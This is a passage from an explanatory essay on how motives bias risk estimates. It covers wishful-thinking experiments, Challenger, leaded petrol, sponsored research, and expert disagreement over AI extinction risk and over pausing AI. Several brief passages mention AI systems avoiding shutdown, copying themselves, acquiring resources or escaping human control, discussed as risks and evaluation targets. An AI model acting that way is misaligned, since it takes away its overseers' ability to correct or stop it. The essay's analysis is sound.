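Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, gave people a stronger reason to want a particular answer. Sixty people in Amsterdam wore a wrist device that could give a painful but harmless electric shock. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In each round, one direction brought a one-in-three chance of a shock in the next eight seconds and the other brought none. The dangerous direction varied between rounds.

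Participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came, and correct answers could earn money, so participants did best by reporting the pattern as accurately as possible. Even so, they were worse at recognising the dangerous patterns than the harmless ones. The researchers used this difference in accuracy to measure wishful thinking, so someone who correctly identified 75% of the harmless patterns but only 65% of the dangerous ones would score 10 points.

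They repeated the experiment with losses of money instead of shocks, and sometimes with harder puzzles, on groups of 221, 426, 407 and 600 people. People were again less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it signalled a possible loss. Different prior beliefs can't explain this, because each person faced both kinds of round and the researchers kept changing which pattern signalled a loss. The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out, which fits Kunda's view that people deceive themselves only as far as the evidence allows. But the first experiment is mostly about plain wishful thinking, because 0.15 seconds is too short a look at a pattern for anyone to construct much of an argument about it.

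The researchers had begun with a model in which people choose how far to deceive themselves, trading comfort against the cost of being wrong. It predicts that wishful thinking, as a difference in belief, will be

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much a person suffers from dread, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock is, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard the evidence makes it to fool oneself. If σqZ is 0.2, M is 2 and λ is 1, then W is 0.4/4, or 10 percentage points. Raising M to 6 halves W to 5 percentage points.

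People's behavior only partly matched the model. Clearer patterns, which raise λ, did reduce the bias. But in the first three experiments larger prizes did not, though people took longer over their answers, and larger losses made them more anxious without significantly increasing the bias. People deceived themselves as the model predicted, but they do not seem to have calculated how far to do so from what they stood to gain or lose.

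In the last experiment, the researchers described the same sort of outcome as a loss to some participants and as a gain to others. The wishful thinking disappeared among those who stood to gain, and they were slightly pessimistic instead. Earlier laboratory studies, nearly all of them about gains, had found mixed results. If the same difference applies to technologies, a town that already relies on the lining may find it harder to believe in the danger than a town still considering it, because the first would be losing something and the second would only be missing a gain. However, nobody in these experiments had to judge a technology.

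Participants in these experiments wanted to avoid the bad outcome itself. They resemble the residents who drink the water more than a mayor whose solution aversion comes from not wanting to lose the savings. Residents who dread kidney disease have a motive to deny the danger even if nobody proposes a remedy.

### When fear raises the estimate

Fear made Engelmann's participants overlook danger, but it can also make people exaggerate it. This may partly explain why photographs of flooded houses raised people's ratings of risk in the experiment that Efendic and colleagues cite. Someone who has lost a kidney to bad water will probably remember that when he reads about the lining, and the memory is likely to frighten him even without a photograph.

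A person may also expect the worst on purpose. Engelmann and colleagues considered whether people might overestimate the chance of a shock because it would hurt less if they were ready for it. In their experiments, the wish for comfort was stronger on average. But some people consistently showed more wishful thinking than others, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular resident will respond to a warning.

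Wanting a remedy can also bias people's judgment of a risk. A resident who has always thought the council too close to its contractors would be pleased to see it rip out their work, so he has a motive to find the lining harmful. He will be as quick to excuse a careless test that came back positive as the mayor is to excuse a careless negative one. Kahan and colleagues likewise described egalitarians as people who welcome warnings about technology because they resent industry.

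Caution is different from motivated reasoning. A mother who gives her baby bottled water after one doubtful test of the tap water may tolerate less risk than other people and still estimate that risk as accurately as they do.

### What reduces the bias

People often reason better when they want to be accurate. Kunda reviewed experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others in which people expected to have to justify their judgements. They relied less on first impressions, considered more alternatives and were less overconfident. But this worked only if people were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, made no difference. A council that wants careful estimates should therefore announce, before the laboratory reports its results, that each member will have to explain his estimate in public.

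In most of those experiments, the participants had no preferred answer. Kunda suspected that when people do have one, wanting to be accurate might make their judgments worse, because they would work harder to justify the answer they prefer. At the time, nobody had seriously tested this. She also described an experiment in which people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details, which made their predictions less accurate.

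Engelmann and colleagues came closer to a test, since their participants wanted a particular answer but could also earn money by being right. Larger prizes did not reduce wishful thinking in tasks where extra effort did not make people more accurate. In another task, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and could count them. A larger prize reduced wishful thinking in this task among people who worked harder and became more accurate. Urging a councillor to be objective about one ambiguous test may likewise achieve little, whereas paying for a second test would give him more evidence to judge by.

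A more specific method is to consider the opposite. Before rejecting a study, a reader asks whether he would have made the same criticism if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This targets the uneven scrutiny in the death-penalty experiment, where people found fault mainly with the study they disliked. Telling people to be fair is less precise, and Kunda lists several experiments in which instructing or paying people to be accurate failed to remove a bias.

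A councillor might dismiss a positive result because the laboratory soaked only one piece of the lining. If he would have welcomed a negative result from the same piece, he should either withdraw the objection or accept that a negative result would also have been weak evidence. He can treat the two results differently, but only for reasons that come from the test itself. The laboratory's test raises a false alarm for 15% of harmless linings and misses 10% of harmful ones, so he has slightly more reason to doubt a positive result.

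People's views still move towards evidence they dislike. In 2014 a larger experiment repeated the death-penalty study online with 683 people. Alexander Coppock's online appendix on the persistence of survey experiments reports that information for or against the death penalty changed both their beliefs about it and their support for it. In the original study, participants who had read only one report, and no criticisms of it yet, also moved towards its conclusion, whatever they had thought before. So it is usually worth giving people the evidence, even if they will argue with it.

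When people doubt a risk because they dislike the remedy, one could offer a different remedy. A councillor who thinks the only choice is between the lining and a ban might look at the laboratory's figures more calmly once he knows that monthly tests and filters are possible. Climate Advocacy Lab's summary suggests that free-market policies may be among the better ways to persuade conservatives about climate change, though no method clearly worked best. The entry for FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt in 2026 at a related approach, which was to bring conservatives and liberals closer together by presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. That attempt changed the language but not the remedy, so it doesn't refute Campbell and Kay.

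Offering a gentler remedy can also backfire. People may accept that the lining is harmful because they have been promised that filters will be enough, even if only a ban would protect the town. The council could avoid this by having members write down their estimates of the risk before anyone proposes a remedy, although members who attended earlier meetings will probably guess what will be proposed.

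## What a speaker's interests show about a risk claim

The council has a laboratory, but most people have to ask someone else whether a product is dangerous, and the people who sell it often know the most about it. How far to trust the sellers depends on whether they would say something different if the product were dangerous.

Suppose a manufacturer calls its products safe 95% of the time when they are safe and 80% of the time when they are not. You think there is a 10% chance that its new heater is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such heaters, 100 would be dangerous, and the manufacturer would call 80 of those safe. It would also call 855 of the 900 safe ones safe. If it tells you the heater is safe, that should lower your estimate of the chance of danger only slightly, from 10% to 80 in 935, or about 8.6%.

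A warning from the same manufacturer is much stronger evidence. The manufacturer would warn people about 20 of the dangerous heaters and 45 of the safe ones, so the chance that a heater it warns about is dangerous is 20 in 65, or about 31%.

Reassurance from an interested party is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger unless the manufacturer calls its dangerous heaters safe more often than its safe ones. A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is not always more convincing than an independent one. If an independent inspector gives false alarms as often as the manufacturer does but catches 80% of dangerous heaters, the inspector's warning would raise the chance that a heater is dangerous from 10% to 64%. The manufacturer's warning would be stronger evidence than the inspector's only if its reluctance to warn made its false alarms much rarer. If it warned about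 just 1% of safe heaters, its warning would raise the chance to 69%.

These figures are about taking someone's word. If a salesman says a heater switches itself off when it falls over, you can push it over and see. After that, his commission has no bearing on whether the switch works. Rejecting an argument merely because of who makes it is a fallacy, usually called *ad hominem*.

A heater salesman's commission affects what he chooses to show you. He may demonstrate the switch and say nothing about the cable, which overheats. You can check every argument he gives and still be misled by what he leaves out, so it helps to ask a rival salesman what is wrong with the heater.

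### The shuttle's managers and engineers

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report about how reliable people at NASA had thought the shuttle was. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

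The estimates came from different methods. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant the second, they had made an appeal to consequences.

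Estimates for the shuttle's main engines showed a similar gap. Feynman later described asking three engineers to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. Two answered about 1 in 200 and the third answered 1 in 300. Their manager said 1 in 100,000 and sent him a supporting document that gave a probability for almost every part, such as 1 in 10 million for a burst pipe. Nobody could have measured such figures, and Feynman concluded that someone had chosen them to produce the desired total.

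He suggested two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to impress the government and keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they were out of touch with their engineers. He did not need to decide between them, because he objected to how the managers had reached the figure, and that method would have been just as wrong if an honest manager with no budget to protect had used it.

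Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 22% chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 0.025%. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' figure by a likelihood ratio of almost 900.

The night before the launch, NASA also received a warning from Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets. The company advised against launching, though it had a strong reason not to, because its engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice over their engineers' protests. The commission found that they did this to accommodate a major customer. NASA should have given much more weight to the warning than to its withdrawal, since a supplier is much more likely to tell a customer what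 it wants to hear than to advise it not to use the supplier's product.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the compound at a Standard Oil plant. Midgley, who had taken time off the year before to recover from lead poisoning himself, met reporters, washed his hands in the compound, breathed its vapour, and said he could do so every day without harm.

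*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Midgley as one of several scientists who deluded themselves, rather than as a liar. Another was the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Midgley's willingness to breathe the vapour suggests that he was sincere, but it is poor evidence that the vapour was harmless.

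At a government conference in 1925, an Ethyl executive called the company's lead additive for petrol an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether people should give up a way of saving petroleum because some animals had died in experiments. This argument was about whether the risk was acceptable, and it was reasonable if the danger was small. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, said that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was a danger to the public. That put the burden of proof on the critics. For the next four decades, Kehoe did much of the American research on the subject, and the industry paid for it.

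Kehoe found lead in the bodies of people who had little contact with leaded petrol, including villagers in Mexico. He concluded that some lead was natural and that the body could cope with it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson replied that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Patterson estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. If he was right, the people Kehoe had used for comparison were polluted too.

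That is a reason to reject Kehoe's conclusion, and it would be equally good if a charity had paid for the research. But his funding helps explain why the mistake lasted so long, since few people without a stake in the answer were doing research that might have exposed it. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, after the United States began removing lead from petrol and food cans.

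### Who pays for the study

Two famous cases can't show how often sponsors distort research, because people remember the scandals. A better source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They combined papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding.

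Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to conclude in its favour. So if 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. For findings about harm, which matter most here, the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93.

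The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and they were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment. Part of the difference in results may be innocent, because companies may choose to test the products most likely to work. But companies can also compare their drug with a weak dose of a rival, or leave disappointing results unpublished.

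Selective publication can mislead people even if every study is sound. One negative result from the council's laboratory, whose test misses 10% of harmful linings, lowers the chance of harm from 20% to about 3%. Suppose instead that the lining's maker runs the test five times and sends the council one negative result without mentioning the rest. If the errors are independent, the maker would have a negative result to send for 41% of harmful linings and practically all harmless ones. A council that knew about the practice could lower its estimate only to about 9%. To prevent this, the council could require the company to register every test before running it.

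The review gives no figure that applies to AI, because it covers an industry with regulators, control groups and thousands of comparable studies, and forecasts about future AI have little of this. But it shows that a sponsor's influence can be real but moderate, and can persist despite ordinary quality checks.

### Developers who reassure

In disputes about AI, each side says the other has been paid to believe what it believes. One way to test such a charge is to see whether it would be equally plausible with the parties swapped. If it would, you can't tell from motive alone who is wrong, and you need other evidence that the motive has distorted somebody's judgement.

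AI developers profit from the technology, which gives them a motive to play down its danger, and critics accuse them of doing so. But several developers have given alarming figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race* treats even this as too optimistic. It compares him to a contractor who has never built a bridge but says the chance of running into difficulties is at most 20%.

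Besides motive, the comparison relies on the fact that people planning complicated projects are usually overconfident. The supplement adds that AI companies have no detailed plan for controlling a superintelligence. If that is true, it is a good reason to distrust a low estimate, but it does not show that the right figure is close to 100%. The supplement also suggests, as a guess, that developers may not fully believe their own warnings.

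O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 survey answers that AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we would expect if their employers' interests influenced their views. But similar shares in each sector thought that most people don't understand the potential risks. When asked what one thing worried them most, researchers in firms were also somewhat more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%). Their concern about hype is hard to explain as an attempt to protect an employer's share price.

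Researchers' concerns varied more with their beliefs about AI's future than with where they worked. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who did not think artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and of 2% of those who did. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk, but also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. This fits poorly with the theory that people deny a danger to avoid a slowdown. The survey can't rule out that employers influence these beliefs, and only about 5% of the people invited completed it.

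### Organisations that warn

Charities and research institutes that work on AI safety raise money by saying that AI is dangerous. A critic can argue that they could hardly announce that the danger had passed, since their donors would leave. This is the reverse of the charge against developers, so here a reassurance would be stronger evidence than a warning. If an organisation warned about 95% of dangerous technologies and 80% of safe ones, its warning would raise the chance of danger only from 10% to about 12%. If it said that a technology was safe, the chance would fall to about 3%.

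The financial stakes are unequal, because a successful AI company can make its founders billionaires and a charity cannot. Many safety researchers could also earn more by working for a developer. But people also have their pride at stake. Someone who has warned of disaster for 20 years might find it humiliating to say they were wrong, and so might someone who has mocked such warnings for as long.

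It helps to ask whether a speaker's belief or income came first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, began in 2000 as an attempt to build advanced AI sooner. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this was dangerous long before people could earn much by saying so. On the other side, a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, says he argued publicly against claims of AI risk before he planned to start the company. Both histories count against the idea that a salary created the belief, although a salary can still make a belief harder to give up.

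People also choose jobs that suit what they already think. A comment on a forum post, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, compares surveys of AI safety specialists with surveys of philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists. Religious people are more likely to study philosophy of religion, so its specialists are a poor guide to what philosophers in general believe. Likewise, someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to spend a career trying to make it safe. This would make safety researchers more worried than other experts even if no donor had influenced them.

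### Warnings as publicity

If developers lose money by warning people, their warnings deserve attention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this reasoning when it cites Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as people who recognise the danger of the technology they are building. But some critics think such warnings are good for business. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors, and frightened legislators might pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

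If the critics are right, the warnings are much weaker evidence. Suppose that, because of the publicity, a company would warn about 30% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. Its warning would then raise the estimated chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 14%, not to 31%.

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun accused the heads of leading AI companies of lobbying for rules that would protect them. But LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered from such rules, so his accusation also served his employer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Ng's explanation does not fit Hinton's case,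 though that case does not show that every warning is sincere.

The evidence about companies is mixed. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" shortly before he helped found OpenAI in 2015, so he was not advertising one of its products. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests, though, that such talk may have brought executives attention and tens of millions of dollars from worried funders. In 2024 California considered a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing over $100 million to train. Most smaller rivals would have been exempt, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should make the rules. Its opposition is surprising if its warnings were meant to bring about burdensome regulation, but less so if it wanted regulation that suited it better.

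A critic may say that developers reassure people to protect their profits and warn people to attract investors. On that view, developers' interests can explain whatever they say, so their statements aren't evidence either way, and the critic can't also quote Amodei's 25% estimate as proof of danger. A company's actions may be more informative, since delaying a profitable product is harder to explain as publicity than giving an interview.

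### A survey of why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in AI how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average answers:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
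| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If commercial interests explained most of the disagreement, industry staff's answers should differ clearly from academics'. Industry staff were slightly more sceptical than academics on the first two statements and slightly less on the others, and they were the group least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Safety researchers' answers differed a lot from the other groups' on the first and third statements, but this could be because of their funding, what they have learned or the beliefs that led them into the field.

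The groups were also tiny. The published averages are consistent with groups of 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. With groups this small, the 0.3-point gap between industry and academics on the first statement could easily be due to chance, but the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers probably is not. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part.

Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with research on AI safety. Only 21% of participants knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But a sceptic could reply that doubt causes the unfamiliarity, since people who find an idea implausible seldom study its vocabulary. Participants also read a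 short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and it barely changed their views, though a few minutes' reading may have been too little.

A Cambridge fellowship in AI safety sponsored the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers who answered it. That is no reason to reject the survey's figures, but the Cochrane review suggests checking them against the survey's conclusions. Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but the correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

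### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people to argue about AI risk at length. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side changed the other's mind much.

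*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023. The institute chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

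Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the remaining gap, because each group could state the other's best arguments well.

Commercial interests can't explain much of this gap, since most of the sceptics were forecasters and not AI developers. Forecasters may prefer low numbers because predicting a disaster that never comes is embarrassing, whereas nobody would survive to criticise them for wrongly putting extinction at 0.1%. Safety researchers, on the other side, may need the danger to seem urgent. Yet six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, and three of the six said they did so because people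 had begun to take the risk more seriously. Someone who depended on alarm would have had little reason to do this, though the report kept participants anonymous, so they risked little by being candid.

The institute's funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for work on AI safety, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts. That is a reason not to treat those 11 people as typical. The funder's role matters less to the size of the gap, because the institute chose the two groups because they strongly disagreed, and it would have found a large gap whoever paid.

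Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When asked how likely a wider range of very bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought more about the species that died out after humans arrived.

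These differences don't rule out motives, since a person may find one picture of the future more plausible partly because it suits him. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible influence but did not measure it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, likewise finds that people differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas of cause and effect. It makes no claim about why people hold these views, and notes that the arguments they give may not be what convinced them.

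Stubbornness is not good evidence of a financial motive either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had worked with their opponents on research, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. People who argue about AI for eight weeks and hardly change their views are behaving much as other scholars do.

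The participants identified evidence that might bring them closer together. The best candidate was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between one typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small, but evaluators can run such a test without first settling whether anyone's salary has affected their judgement.

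## Benefits, costs and risk in the debate over pausing or accelerating AI

Public argument about AI is mostly about whether developers should slow down, stop or go faster. Benefits and costs are relevant to that decision, but problems arise when people also use them to judge how dangerous AI is. It takes a close reading of what someone wrote to tell whether they have done this.

### Lives lost to delay

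In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the investor Marc Andreessen made one of the most forceful arguments for developing AI quickly. He expected AI to prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He concluded that slowing it down would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

Andreessen used these lives as a counterweight, not as evidence that AI is harmless. He had argued separately, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, that AI is harmless because it is a machine that people build and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This reason supports a claim about risk without relying on AI's benefits, but it is not a very good one. Bengio answers similar claims in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* by arguing that the danger depends on what an AI system can do and what goals it has, and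 that a system may not need to be conscious to be dangerous.

Calling delay "murder" also assumes that it causes more deaths than it prevents, which depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a year's delay causes ten million deaths. It would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people by more than 0.125 percentage points. Andreessen sees no such danger, so he doesn't count any lives that delay might save. His case therefore depends on the toaster argument, regardless of how many patients are waiting for a cure.

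Bengio replied to arguments like this one that a rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons, and that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer "a bit later". He imagined medical breakthroughs that quickly double life expectancy but bring a risk that everyone will die or lose their freedom, and concluded that the bet "is not worth much". This conclusion is also too quick, because the bet is terrible if the risk is 50% and excellent if it is one in a billion. Bostrom's models show how much the answer can vary between those extremes.

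Dario Amodei shares most of Andreessen's hopes for AI, but he wants the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He and Andreessen disagree much more about the danger than about the benefits.

### Losing the race

Another common argument for speed is that if American companies slow down, China will take the lead. Donald Trump made this argument briefly in September 2026 when he rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

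In these remarks Trump named a benefit of going fast and left out the danger. He did not claim that this benefit made AI safe, so he did not make an appeal to consequences. But his slogan is true only if the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can, the winning country will just lose control of its AI before the others do.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) asked whether Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the problem of controlling AI. He did not think international cooperation was possible. This argument can be relevant to risk because a restriction in one country may change who builds the technology and how carefully they build it.

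Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if American developers go as fast as they can, and a 6% chance if they take an extra year. If a less careful rival overtakes them during that year, the chance is 20%. When the chance of being overtaken is 50%, slowing down makes the world more dangerous:

0.50 × 6% + 0.50 × 20% = 13%

When it is only 10%, slowing down makes the world safer:

0.90 × 6% + 0.10 × 20% = 7.4%

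The two policies are equally dangerous when the chance of being overtaken is about 29%, so anyone who uses this argument needs evidence about how far behind the rival is and how careless it would be. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down, which, if right, would favour slowing down. Cowen's doubts about cooperation look a little weaker than they did, given the new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But a hotline is much less than an agreement on speed, and according to Alberto, China's leader Xi Jinping had called Amodei's first proposal a "Cold War playbook".

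Some people who make this argument worry less about accidents than about what an authoritarian government would do with an AI that works. That is a serious reason to avoid losing the race, but it isn't evidence about whether an American system would stay under control, so the 10% in the example would be the same whichever country was the rival.

### The cost of frightening people

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, published by the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) collected warnings about AI that they considered extreme and argued that such language pushes legislators towards rules that could block useful inventions. "Rhetoric has a cost," they wrote. They recalled that fear led the United States to put Japanese people in internment camps during the Second World War and to spy on its own residents after the attacks of 11 September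 2001.

They also wrote that calling a reaction a "technopanic" does not mean the technology is harmless, and that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats". So their main argument is about the effects of calling AI dangerous, and it supports careful wording but does not show that the warnings are false.

The costs they list can also raise the standard of proof for a restriction. One of their examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. It is reasonable to demand much better evidence for that than for requiring companies to report accidents, because a mistaken airstrike would do far more harm than an unnecessary reporting rule.

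Weiss-Blatt and colleagues do draw a conclusion about risk in one place. They argued that because people have so far managed the dangers of nuclear weapons, "the likelihood of successful management is much greater for a nonweapon technology like AI". This argument from a track record has the usual weakness that nobody would be left to record a total failure. It also assumes that weapons are harder to manage than other technologies, but a missile stays in its silo until somebody launches it, and much of the worry about AI is that it might escape human control. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues themselves went on to say that comparing the two risks would be inaccurate and unhelpful.

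### The dangers of standing still

People who want to restrict a technology sometimes talk as though things would stay as they are without it. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* draws on the writer Lewis Anslow's objection to treating stagnation as safer than acceleration. Its main example is the movement against nuclear power, which did not campaign for coal. But people still wanted more electricity, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal. The post argues that stopping AI development today would likewise not stop people from using existing systems to spread disinformation.

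This is a sound comparison between two sets of dangers. The post calls it a "risk-risk tradeoff" and accepts that the balance could favour speeding up, choosing which technologies to develop first, or shutting everything down.

Cowen went further and denied that people could choose "ongoing stasis". He was replying to an imagined reader who asked whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He argued that peace and slow technological change were ending anyway, so the question was whether people would at least get something in return.

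Cowen may be right that the old world is ending, but this does not make every way of leaving it equally safe. If there is time before the change has to happen, some of it can be used to check for dangers and reduce them. To answer the question about the plane, he would have to show either that waiting is about as dangerous as boarding or that nobody could learn anything useful while waiting.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

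Cowen's essay also led to a dispute about what follows from not knowing what AI will do. He pointed out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and said that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He called human extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

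The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He described the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He tried three versions of Cowen's argument and said he had trouble finding a strong one.

Perhaps Cowen meant that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everyone, so people need a strong reason to think AI will. Alexander asked readers to imagine an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody has a record of past starships, but it would be odd to find this reassuring. People can also choose the record that suits them, such as 100 major inventions that did not destroy humanity, or about a dozen human ancestors that more intelligent successors wiped out.

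Or perhaps Cowen meant that there are so many possible futures that each is improbable. How improbable each one is depends on how finely one divides them. Suppose there are 1,000 specific futures, each with a 0.1% chance. If two of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.2%. If 200 do, it is 20%, even though each is still very unlikely.

The third possibility was that people should assume a danger has no chance of happening until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compared this with early reassurances that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus could spread between humans, made before anyone had studied the question.

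Alexander is right that uncertainty alone can't make extinction a distant possibility, but his own rule for complete uncertainty is also flawed. He wrote that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. The rule would also give 50% each to the statements that bloxors are entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green. At most one of these can be true, yet their probabilities would add up to 150%. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% after thinking about the question at length, not by using this rule, and he challenged Cowen to give his own figure.

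He was less fair to the rest of Cowen's essay. He quoted Cowen's remark about distant possibilities and then skipped to the conclusion that "we should take the plunge", leaving out Cowen's arguments that the old stability was ending, that AI could help with other threats to humanity and that waiting might help China. Those are reasons for a policy, and a person could accept them and still think the danger substantial. Cowen also expected many harmful upheavals, supported research on controlling AI and had paid for some of it. The fallacy is therefore in only one step of Cowen's argument.

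Cowen made a good point when he suggested that people become more pessimistic about AI the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments that keep a society going. If so, arguing oneself into a high estimate of the risk is weak evidence that the estimate is right. But this only removes a reason for a high estimate and doesn't supply one for a low estimate. Cowen was also inconsistent, because he predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, which he could not know if nobody can foresee such things.

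A commenter in *Response to Tyler Cowen* pointed out that people can predict some dangers even when they can't predict the distant future. An engineer can say that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Whether AI's dangers can be predicted in this way depends on how much people can learn by examining particular systems.

### How sure people should be before acting

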